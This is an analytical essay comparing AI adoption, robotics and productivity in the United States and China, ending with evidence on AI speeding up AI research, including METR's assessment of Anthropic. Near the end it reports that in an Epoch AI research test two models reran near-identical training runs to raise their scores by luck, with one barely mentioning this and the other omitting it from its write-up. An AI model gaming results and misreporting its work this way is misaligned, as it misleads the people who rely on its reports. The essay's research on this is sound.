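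By a rough calculation from SAS's two questions, about 37 per cent of the American organisations that used generative AI said they had fully implemented it (24 ÷ 65), compared with 23 per cent of the Chinese ones (19 ÷ 83). That fits Ding's view that China is good at starting but slower to follow through. But the survey is more than two years old, respondents decided for themselves what "fully" meant, and the gap between 19 and 24 per cent is small for a survey of this kind.

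CSIS also cite a McKinsey survey from March 2025 that found AI use of 56 per cent in Greater China and 57 per cent in North America. CSIS present these figures as shares of organisations, but they seem to be shares of respondents. The totals are the sum of people who used AI only for work and people who used it both at work and privately, which were 25 and 31 per cent in Greater China and 15 and 42 per cent in North America. The survey therefore suggests that business people in the two regions were about equally likely to use AI at work, but it is weaker evidence about their companies.

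The most dramatic Chinese figure comes from the research company IDC, which found that 47.5 per cent of Chinese industrial enterprises used AI or AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) in 2025, up from 9.6 per cent in 2024. China Innovation Watch considers it clear that use is rising but concedes that a fivefold rise deserves scrutiny. China's planning agency was already quoting the figure in August 2025, so the rise took well under two years. Real adoption could have risen that fast after DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January. But a change in what IDC counted could also have produced the jump, as the broader Census question did among large American firms. The 47.5 per cent can't be compared with the American 25 per cent without IDC's questions and sample.

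### How much people use it

Users in both countries do fairly simple things with AI. CNNIC found that 76 per cent of Chinese users use it mainly to answer questions, while only 10.8 per cent generate code. China Innovation Watch compares this with OpenAI's analysis of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations, which found that people were asking questions in about half of them. S&P Global found that a higher share of Chinese users, 16 per cent, used AI for coding, but this was still the least common activity in its survey.

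Time spent is a better measure of depth. TechNode reports that users of Chinese AI apps average 183 minutes a month over about 93 sessions, or about six minutes a day and two minutes per session. Executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues averaged an hour and a half a week, or roughly 390 minutes a month. We can't tell from these figures which country uses AI more intensively, because the first covers ordinary app users and the second covers senior managers in four rich countries. Neither average suggests that AI took up much of the working day.

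Minutes spent in apps are also becoming a less reliable measure of AI use. An employee can set an agent to work on a program for hours and check the result in five minutes, which would look like light use. The AI that matters most for productivity may not appear in app data, for instance if a bank runs a model on its own servers to check loan applications.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, similarly finds that AI adoption is growing rapidly among American businesses but that most use it little or not at all. The evidence on how far firms have reorganised work around AI is too thin to rank the two countries. This weakens the case that China would gain from a freeze, because the available figures show that the two countries are roughly equal in trying AI and show very little about deeper use.

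### What AI Plus promises

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its AI Plus plan in August 2025. The name echoes Internet Plus, a 2015 campaign that encouraged restaurants, taxis and shops to do business online. The plan has six priority areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, social well-being, governance and global cooperation. Its proposals include AI-assisted diagnosis in local clinics, farm robots and new research methods for philosophers. The newsletter Geopolitechs published an English translation.

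The plan's main targets are for adoption of "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Terminals are devices, and the plan's examples include connected cars, smart-home equipment, robots, wearables, and phones and computers with built-in AI.

The State Council did not define penetration, so the percentage could refer to people, households, firms or devices. It also did not specify how often someone must use an application, or whether owning a device is enough. Geopolitechs took 70 per cent to mean 70 per cent of people in China, while Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, took the later target to mean applications across 90 per cent of large parts of the economy.

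If owning a device with built-in AI is enough, China could come close to its targets with hardly any change in how people work. Suppose every phone sold in China from the start of 2026 has built-in AI, and people replace their phones every three years. Two-thirds of phone owners would then have AI by the end of 2027, and all of them by the end of 2028. But if penetration meant the share of firms that had reorganised their work around AI, 70 per cent by 2027 would be far higher than surveys have found in any country. Beijing could therefore announce success in 2027 using a definition that has almost nothing to do with diffusion in Ding's sense.

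### How the plan is supposed to work

Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, thinks the plan's vagueness matters little for carrying it out. He studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and describes such plans as a call from the top leadership that everyone else answers. Officials who do something visible for the chosen technology can expect better performance reviews and faster promotion. After a national AI plan in 2017, one development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan, then about $1.3 billion, into an AI investment fund and offered research subsidies to firms that moved there. A police branch in Beijing bought software for tracking people on security cameras. Many such projects were wasteful, but private investors and graduates also rushed into the field, and Sheehan believes the 2015 and 2017 campaigns did speed up the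 industries they targeted.

AI Plus comes at a worse time for this method. Sheehan notes that Chinese government revenue fell from about 25 per cent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 per cent in 2025, largely because local governments could no longer sell as much land to developers. Investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Singer, also at Carnegie, expects the plan to fall short mainly because venture capital is scarce. He argues that mobile payments already worked when investors paid to spread them, whereas a hospital needs months or years of development before it can rely on AI in daily routines.

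The argument that money is short has weakened somewhat since Sheehan and Singer made it in September 2025. Investors are more willing to back young companies if they can later sell their shares, and CSIS describes a run of stock-market listings, including 114 in Hong Kong that raised $37 billion. Sheehan himself gives reasons for optimism. AI companies and advanced factories are concentrated in the richest cities, which have more cash and can work out what is profitable before others copy it. Money is less likely to solve the problem Singer describes in hospitals, because the technology has to be fitted to each one.

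In February 2026 The Wire China blamed China's low use of AI on weak demand rather than supply, and described technology companies handing out cash gifts to attract users. Caixin's *The Structural Flaws Haunting China’s AI Rollout* (2026) criticised a "dangerous path dependence on supply-side logic". The later figures for app users suggest that many people want AI when it is free, but in S&P Global's survey only 24 per cent of Chinese users paid for an AI tool, compared with 34 per cent in South Korea and 44 per cent in India. Free and cheap models help AI spread, but companies that earn little from customers have less to spend on helping them use the product well.

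In a second article, *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer warns of waste if local governments all subsidise the same things. China's recent history suggests that such waste need not prevent diffusion. Total profits in the electric-vehicle industry fell by a third between 2017 and 2024, according to CSIS, while electric cars spread faster in China than anywhere else. But waste does reduce the benefit. If ten cities each pay for a hospital model when two would have been enough, hospitals may get AI sooner, but the country will have spent labour and capital on eight models that add nothing to output.

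Singer also writes that if the plan works quickly, graduates might find that the jobs they trained for have disappeared. Youth unemployment in China already exceeded 17 per cent in 2025, and taxi drivers in Wuhan have protested against driverless cars. In AI Plus, the State Council called for assessments of employment risk. Sheehan regards AI Plus as the highest-level Chinese document he has seen that addresses the issue directly. Drezner found such politics missing from Ding's theory. A government that fears unrest may slow the uses of AI that save the most labour, which are often the ones that raise productivity most.

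In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the German think tank MERICS, Arcesati also reads the targets as signals to officials and firms. She suggests judging the plan by output per worker in each industry. This measure would avoid the problem with penetration and show if a campaign had put AI in thousands of offices without changing what they produce.

### American policy on adoption

The United States has no national target for AI use, but the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 identified slow adoption, especially in large and established organisations, as an obstacle. It recommended more training for workers, standards for particular industries, and places where firms could test AI under relaxed rules. The government has also tried to increase its own use of AI. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to offer their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar.

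Other policies have mixed effects on AI adoption. A 2025 tax law lets firms deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year, which makes servers and robots cheaper but does less for a firm whose main expense is retraining staff and rewriting procedures. In its 2026 budget request, the administration proposed ending federal support for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centres that help small manufacturers adopt new methods. A government guided by Ding's theory would be more likely to expand the programme.

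According to CSIS, American policy relies mainly on the expectation that frontier AI will bring large gains by itself, which leaves diffusion largely to private companies. These companies have advantages, including the widespread use of cloud computing that made the United States look strong in Ding's measurements. Software companies can also add AI to the programs that office workers already use every day. But adding AI to a program is much easier than changing how people work, and nobody in Washington is responsible for seeing that firms make that change.

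Cheap Chinese models have so far contributed less to the spread of AI in the United States than the House committee's findings might suggest. Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6 per cent of American consumers who used AI used open-source models, and payment data showing that a similarly low share of businesses used the platforms associated with them. These data can miss companies that use such models, and customers of a company such as Airbnb might never know that they were talking to Qwen. Services that let developers switch between models have recorded large gains for open ones, so the low shares may not last.

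### What AI has added to productivity

American spending on AI is now large enough to affect GDP, but this doesn't mean that AI has made firms more productive. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how different the economy would be without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026 the extra investment had reached 1.3 per cent of GDP. Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, assumes that three-quarters of it went on imports, which add nothing to American output. The investment therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the effect of rising share prices. Much of that boost would have come from construction even if nobody had used the finished data centres. The simulation excludes the benefits of using AI, and Furman calls the signs of them "debatable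 and not large".

In July, Furman gave a rough estimate that AI may have contributed about half a percentage point in total to American productivity growth since 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Output per hour had grown by an average of 2.1 per cent a year since the end of 2019, or about 14 per cent altogether, so AI would account for less than 4 per cent of that growth.

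Such a small total could hide large gains at a few firms. Furman thinks that perhaps 10 per cent of firms have worked out how to use AI and become much more productive. Most have barely started, and some are temporarily less productive because they have hired people to experiment with it. If firms producing a tenth of national output had raised their productivity by 5 per cent and the others had stayed the same, the national gain would be 0.5 per cent, about what he estimates. Economists call an early dip in productivity followed by a rise a J-curve, which is what David's history of the electric motor would lead one to expect.

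Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who helped develop the J-curve, believes that the rise has begun. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported in February that Brynjolfsson saw the doubling of American productivity growth in 2025 as a move into the "harvest phase". But Carollo and colleagues found that most of the pickup in recent years began before generative AI had spread, and they attribute it mainly to other causes. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD whom the Yicai report also quotes, calculates that the growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, and that total factor productivity fell in 2026. Output per hour can rise just because workers have more equipment, which is likely when companies are buying so many computers.

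In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on productivity or employment at their firm in the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Furman is more hopeful and thinks growth in output per hour could rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 per cent a year. He also said that firms use only a small part of what existing models can do, so productivity could keep rising even if the models stopped improving.

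In China the gains are harder to isolate. Official statistics show that output per worker rose by 4.9 per cent in 2024, but heavy investment and the movement of workers out of farming raise that figure with or without AI. China Innovation Watch argues that Chinese manufacturers are building up a productivity advantage, citing IDC's penetration figure and a government programme of model factories where AI is present in more than 70 per cent of business activities. Officials choose these factories because they are advanced, so they are a poor guide to ordinary factories. The presence of AI in most of a factory's activities also doesn't show whether, or by how much, its output per worker has risen.

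## Whether factories and robots count as AI diffusion

China's lead over the United States is far larger in factory robots than in chatbots. In 2024 China had about 2,027,000 industrial robots in use, according to the yearly count by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, cited in China Daily (2025). The United States had about 393,700. Chinese factories installed 295,000 robots that year, and American factories about 34,000.

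The gap then widened. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, reports 354,000 robot installations in China in 2025 and almost 38,500 in the United States. China accounted for 59 per cent of the world total and installed about nine times as many robots as the United States.

These numbers show that Chinese manufacturers invest heavily in automation. They are weaker evidence of AI diffusion, because a robot may not use AI, and a country can have many robots simply because it has many factories.

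### Robots per worker

Allowing for the size of the workforce reverses the order. IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* gives 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in China in 2024 and 307 in the United States, which puts China 22nd in the world and the United States 8th. China used to rank much higher. The IFR's original figure for 2023 was 470, the third highest in the world, but China's statistics bureau has since revised its data on the workforce. The new figures imply that China has

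2,027,000 ÷ 0.0166 ≈ 122 million

manufacturing workers, compared with about 13 million in the United States. China therefore has five times as many robots but more than nine times as many people for them to work beside.

China's robot density rose 17 per cent in a year, while North America's rose 4 per cent. At those rates, China would match the United States around 2030. Jeff Burnstein, who heads an American automation trade association, told The Robot Report that China was likely to advance quickly at its present pace.

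Wages also affect the comparison. A robot that does one worker's job saves less money where workers earn less, so Chinese factories should have fewer robots per worker than factories in higher-wage countries, even if both are equally good at adopting robots. The IFR's ranking does not adjust for wages.

Diffusion theory is about whole economies, so it makes sense to divide the number of robots by everyone employed. With roughly 730 million people employed in China and 160 million in the United States, China has about 28 robots per 10,000 workers and the United States about 25. Chinese factories have fewer robots per worker than American ones, but they employ a larger share of the workforce, and the two differences roughly cancel out.

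### How much AI the robots contain

*Embodied AI*, a MERICS report by Chang, Arcesati and Junusova (2026), says that most robots in Chinese factories are fixed machines that do one job, such as assembly or sorting. A technician typically programs a welding arm by guiding it through a series of positions, which it then repeats thousands of times a day without improving. If a car door arrives two centimetres out of place, the arm welds the wrong spot, so the factory needs clamps and conveyors that put every door in the same position. Such robots can raise productivity a great deal, but they spread a technology that General Motors was already using in 1961.

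AI more often enters a factory through machine vision or planning software. A camera with a trained image-recognition model can find a part lying at an angle and pass its position to an otherwise conventional robot. It can also detect scratches on phone screens without a robot. Scheduling software decides the order in which a plant runs its jobs, and some of it learns from past delays. The IFR's totals leave out AI that works without a robot, and they don't separate robots with trained vision from those without it. IDC's figure for AI use in Chinese industry presumably covers many of these uses, but it doesn't distinguish a plant with one AI camera from a plant that plans all its work with AI.

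Embodied AI is AI that controls machines acting in the physical world. Driverless taxis are its most mature form, and both countries have them. For robots, the leading approach is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the red box on the shelf" into movements. Google DeepMind pioneered this approach with RT-2. A robot running such a model could in principle handle a box that nobody had programmed it to handle.

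In practice the models are still narrow. Galbot, a Beijing company, uses separate models for grasping, navigation and shop work. CSET's *Physical AI*, a February 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the mature software, hardware and data robots need to move autonomously through changing surroundings did not yet exist at scale. China's plans also treat this as future work. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes the five-year plan that began in 2026 as a turn towards physical uses of AI after a decade of conventional automation.

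### What humanoid robots do

Chinese companies sold about 12,868 humanoid robots in 2025 and leading American companies about 450, according to *The U.S. Humanoid Robot Industry Is Falling Behind* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF. Unitree and AgiBot sold more than 10,000 of the Chinese robots. OODA Loop's *China Humanoid Makers Hold 97% of Global Shipments, Report Says* (2026) cites an estimate of 19,100 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier. But Chinese humanoid sales in 2025 equalled less than 4 per cent of the number of industrial robots China installed.

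Many buyers want humanoid robots for training, research or education rather than labour. Chang and colleagues list training centres and research laboratories among the main users, and Unitree earns most of its revenue from the education sector, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robotics and world models are AI's next frontier*. Most humanoids in factories are there on trial. UBTech's Walker robots inspect products, sort materials and assemble simple components in electric-car plants, and Kepler's K2 carries loads of up to 30 kilograms. UBTech's founder has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people. Humanoids that dance or kickbox in promotional videos usually follow a script or a remote operator. Techstrong's *Bodies Brains LINKED* (2026) examined the best-documented deployments, including those at BMW and the Chinese electronics maker Longcheer, and concluded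 that the industry was scaling up robot hardware faster than it was proving that the robots could work independently.

Industrial humanoids are also expensive. Chinese ones cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average. Guotai Securities, a Chinese broker, estimated that they would pay off at 160,000 yuan, the cost of employing a worker for two years at 80,000 yuan a year. That assumes the robot does a whole worker's job. At half the efficiency and the same hours, a robot bought at current prices would save 40,000 yuan a year and take 7.5 to 12.5 years to pay for itself, before repairs and electricity. Running it for two shifts would cut that to about four to six years, still well over two.

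But price is not the only obstacle, since a cheap robot is of little use to a factory if it can't do the work. Unitree's small G1 costs about €11,650, well below Guotai's threshold, yet most of the company's business is in education.

### What a survey of 1,181 companies shows

*AI Development in the United States and China*, an August 2026 report by the American research institute RAND, counted companies instead of robots. According to Huxiu's *美智库* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary, the researchers started with 26,629 organisations from databases of careers, scientific papers and patents and from rankings of AI companies. They kept only for-profit companies with headquarters in either country and direct evidence of developing their own AI, which left 743 American and 438 Chinese companies.

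AI did most of the sorting. Huxiu's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026), a second summary, explains that the screening model had to reject a company if the model's own reasoning contained words such as "possibly". Search agents, most of them running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then classified each company's products, industries and methods.

The American and Chinese companies were similar in their technology. In each country, 19 per cent developed foundation models, the large models that others adapt for particular tasks. Another 19 per cent in each used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, though American companies mostly applied it to language models and Chinese ones to robots. The companies differed more in their products and industries. The numbers of companies in the table below are calculated from RAND's percentages.

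| | US share | China share | US companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make only software | 61% | 26% | 453 | 114 |
| Serve manufacturing | 15% | 30% | 111 | 131 |
| Serve transport | 15% | 26% | 111 | 114 |
| Serve health care and life sciences | 28% | 17% | 208 | 74 |
| Make humanoid robots | 2% | 12% | 15 | 53 |

The United States and China differ less in the number of companies than in the shares. RAND found nearly as many American as Chinese developers in manufacturing and transport. The American shares are lower mainly because the United States has many more companies in other fields. Of the groups in the table, only humanoid makers are much more numerous in China.

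The Chinese numbers are minimums, however. RAND relied mainly on English-language sources, and much Chinese AI development happens inside state-owned companies, banks and power utilities that publish little about it. China's planning agency counts around 150 humanoid robot makers, nearly three times as many as RAND found, although some of these companies may use AI that others developed.

The researchers checked the AI's classifications by hand for only 25 companies, and kept the variables on which people and AI agreed more than 90 per cent of the time. Agreement on 23 of the 25 companies would be consistent with a true rate from about 74 to 99 per cent. Errors that large are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 61 to 26 per cent, but they could explain a small one, such as the 7 per cent of American and 3 per cent of Chinese companies that work on cybersecurity.

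The main problem with using RAND's survey to measure diffusion is that it leaves out companies that only use or install AI developed by others. The data exclude a furniture factory that buys an inspection system and the firm that installs it, yet Ding's theory is largely about such firms. The survey also gives the carmaker BYD the same weight as a small start-up. It shows which industries AI developers are trying to serve, but not how many customers they have.

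One result comes closer to measuring use. Among the Chinese developers, 57 per cent belong to a larger, diversified group, compared with 29 per cent of the American ones. The Chinese developers are also more likely to develop AI mainly for use inside their own company or group, at 16 per cent compared with 10 per cent. An AI team in a power company, for example, has a customer from the start and colleagues who know the work, which may ease the slow process of fitting the technology to the business.

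### Making robots and using them

A country that dominates robot manufacturing is strong in one industry, as Germany was in dyes and Japan in consumer electronics, and such strength matters little in diffusion theory. Using robots in many industries counts as diffusion, wherever the robots are made. A Japanese robot in a Chinese furniture factory therefore adds to China's diffusion. When a German laboratory uses a robot made by the Chinese firm Unitree, China gains only industrial strength.

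| China's strength | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 97% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 | Strength in one industry |
| 63% of the key companies that supply humanoid parts | Strength in one industry |
| 55% of its home market for industrial robots in 2025 | Strength in one industry |
| 354,000 industrial robots installed in 2025 | Diffusion, mostly of conventional automation |
| About 100,000 of these outside the three largest user industries | Diffusion across industries |

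Analysts disagree about how strong China's robot makers are. IntelliNews' *China installs more industrial robots than rest of world combined* (2025) reports that they held 55 per cent of their home market in 2025, slightly less than the 57 per cent of 2024 but far more than the roughly 28 per cent of the preceding decade. The 195,000 robots they sold in China alone made up almost a third of worldwide installations. Yet the Foundation for American Innovation's *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2026) calls China a secondary player and gives Japanese and European firms about 85 per cent of the market for traditional industrial robots. The two sources may define the market differently, and expensive robots count for more when the market is measured by value rather than by units. Chang and colleagues also find that foreign firms dominate the high end. One German and two Japanese companies supply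 90 per cent of the special screws robots use for precise positioning.

The evidence on use is better for China than that dispute suggests. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) lists 96,400 robots installed in China in 2025 by electronics and electrical firms, 78,900 by carmakers, and 78,700 by metal and machinery firms. That leaves about 100,000 for all other industries, more than two and a half times what the whole United States installed. Installations are also less concentrated in China, where the largest user, electronics, took 27 per cent. In the United States, the car industry took about 36 per cent, according to preliminary figures in IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). These figures are hard to reconcile with the view that China is generally bad at getting technology into ordinary firms, although they don't show how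 many robots went to small factories.

Robots still affect only part of the economy. Manufacturing makes up about a quarter of China's output and a tenth of America's, so a 10 per cent rise in manufacturing productivity would add roughly 2.5 per cent to Chinese output and 1 per cent to American output. The same rise in services productivity would add nearly 6 per cent in China and 8 per cent in the United States. China would therefore gain more from progress in its offices, shops and hospitals than from equal progress in its factories. Japan led the world in making and using industrial robots in the 1980s but fell behind in the computer age.

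A strong robot industry can help a country use robots, since its factories get low prices and help from nearby engineers. ITIF repeats its earlier judgement that many Chinese robots are 80 per cent as good as the best foreign ones and much cheaper. But foreign factories can buy Chinese robots too, unless their governments tax or ban the imports.

### How factories could improve AI

If manufacturing improved a country's AI, a lead in using AI could eventually produce a lead in models too. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open models spread AI through factories, logistics and robots, which then generate real-world data. According to Cheung's *The Deployment Gap* (2026), these data improve both models and machines, better machines are less risky to buy, and new customers produce more data. CSIS adds that early productivity gains could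 also support further advances in models and AI infrastructure.

The Chinese government is trying to start this cycle by finding the first customers. In June 2026 it launched a campaign to identify more than 100 valuable uses for embodied AI by the end of the year and to build the capacity to deploy tens of thousands of humanoid robots. State-owned companies must provide real workplaces and assess whether the robots raise productivity. Cheung thinks American companies have excellent research but too few early customers, so they fail to get from a prototype to large-scale production.

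The two million robots already in Chinese factories contribute less to this cycle than one might expect from their number. An arm that repeats one movement produces very little data that would teach another robot to pick up an unfamiliar object. To teach that, developers need images and measurements of touch and force from varied attempts, including failures. Chang and colleagues report that such data are scarce and hard to share, because hardware and software differ so much between companies. AgiBot collects its own data at sites where robots practise tasks, while Galbot prefers simulated data made with software from the American chip company Nvidia. The United States has more computing power than China, and this will matter more than the number of robots at work if simulation proves good enough.

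The argument about cheaper hardware is stronger. In many industries, costs fall by around a fifth each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If humanoid prices did the same, four doublings would bring a robot that costs 400,000 yuan close to Guotai's threshold:

400,000 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 164,000.

Makers would need to raise cumulative humanoid production to about sixteen times its level at the end of 2025. OODA Loop cites a forecast of about 60,000 shipments in 2026 and half a million by 2030, which would get them there around 2028. But the forecast depends on continued demand, which may not last if the robots remain half as efficient as people.

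Manufacturing experience also matters, because engineers learn from each model they build. Chinese carmakers already use batteries, cameras and navigation software from their electric cars in robots. ITIF argues that these advantages make a lost lead very hard to regain. The history of industrial robots gives some reason to doubt this. American firms invented them, Japanese and European firms took the lead, and Chinese firms are now taking market share from the Japanese and European firms.

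### Whether better models have to come first

Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, told a conference in Beijing in August 2026 that robotics was approaching its own "ChatGPT moment". *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reports that he expects explosive growth once there are critical breakthroughs in software and embodied intelligence. Because Unitree already sells thousands of humanoids, his view is good evidence that hardware is not the main thing missing.

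Frontier models could supply some of the abilities robots need. Vision-language-action models usually build on a model trained on text and images, so they inherit its ability to recognise objects and follow instructions. A strong coding model can also write control software or create simulated rooms for robots to train in. Chang and colleagues find that Chinese companies still look to American research for breakthroughs in robot intelligence, and that most of the leading ones use Nvidia's software or its onboard computers. If general models make robots useful, an American laboratory's lead of a few months may be worth more than years of practice in Chinese workplaces.

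But the United States would not necessarily gain the most from such a breakthrough. A robot that must react in a fraction of a second normally runs a small model on its own computer, and a Chinese company can adapt an open-weight one. China could also produce the robot bodies immediately, while American companies would have to buy them abroad or expand their own production from a few hundred a year.

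Many Chinese researchers think AI progress depends on robots rather than the other way round. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* describes a broad movement in China towards the view that intelligence develops through the interaction of a brain, a body and its surroundings, which would make robots a route to general AI. RAND's researchers leave the matter open, according to Huxiu. China's wider range of embodied AI gives it a hedge that the United States lacks in case stronger AI has to come through robots and learning from the physical world, but the hedge will be an expensive one if that proves unnecessary.

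So far the evidence suggests that software is the bottleneck, because Chinese makers have multiplied their output of humanoids but haven't yet shown that the robots can do a full day's work unaided. The evidence doesn't show whether better software will come from larger general models or from practice on the job. A direct test would be to give the same unfamiliar factory job to Chinese robots with long work experience and to American robots with stronger models but less experience.

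## The case that the frontier decides

Diffusion theory assumes that a lead in invention is temporary, and that a new technology does little for a country until ordinary firms have learned to use it. People who expect the most capable models to decide national power think at least one of these assumptions won't hold for AI. They have four main arguments. AI may speed up its own development, so that a small lead grows. Some uses, such as hacking, give a country power without changing its economy. AI spreads faster than electricity did and can do some of the engineering needed to adopt it. And a technology has to be invented before it can spread. These arguments are largely independent.

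### AI that speeds up AI research

AI models write code for the experiments that lead to their successors and help run those experiments, whereas electric motors did little to help engineers design better motors. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, on a loosely worded instruction. If better models speed up research and faster research produces better models, a country that is slightly ahead could widen its lead.

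The best evidence that this has begun comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

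For overall progress to double, researchers must have sped up far more than twofold, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The reasoning has three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute and on better methods. Suppose the two used to contribute equally, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. For total progress to double, methods must improve three times as fast, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1.
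2. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and the computing power stays on its old path, labour must become 3² = 9 times as productive.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the requirement further.

Cotra estimates roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. A naive extrapolation of the trend leads to AI far beyond human ability within a year.

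The twofold estimate is uncertain. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't check the central finding. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that donations fund METR and that it takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models.

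In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR did not simply accept Anthropic's account, and considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic told securities regulators that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

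Researchers also dispute how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Counting that extra power reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80 per cent to less than half. In Cotra's example, if computing power for experiments also tripled, labour would need to become only three times as productive instead of nine. Anthropic reports that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also of METR, infers from this that coding agents alone at least doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with this inference, which assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before.

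### Long tasks and poor judgement

METR also measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

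The trend in time horizons is more certain than their lengths. The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Equal multiples of length also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

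Most of these tasks have answers that a computer can check, which also makes them easy to train on. In April 2026, Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures, mainly in programming and mathematics. Work inside the companies is messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated lengths are 33 and 41 times as long as the measured ones.

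In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a test of whether AI could carry out a whole research project. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 for a new training technique and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips. They compared the results with a recent human invention, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the paper about it. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

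Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by luck. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left it out. Two newer models, which had probably seen the paper during training, did not match the human result either.

The standard was demanding because Epoch AI chose a technique that had worked. Most human researchers would probably fail if asked to equal a successful new paper on a fixed budget. Still, other tests found a similar weakness. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a July trial in which agents attempted open-ended AI research. Nine of eleven researchers had expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors. The agents did not, but one reviewer called their experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful,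 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These failures are compatible with METR's finding at Anthropic, where people still choose many of the questions and AI does much of the work of answering them. AI can greatly speed up a laboratory long before it can replace one. But human judgement could limit the speed-up. If choosing and interpreting experiments takes a tenth of the time, and AI can't shorten that part, research can't go more than ten times as fast. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

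### Whether a faster leader pulls away

Even if AI speeds up research, the leader pulls away only if rivals can't speed up in the same way. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its pace doubles, and measure capability in months of progress at the old pace. A year later, the result depends on the follower:

| Who accelerates | Capability gap after a year | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 6 months |
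| The leader, then the follower six months later | 12 | 6 months |
| Only the leader | 18 | 9 months |

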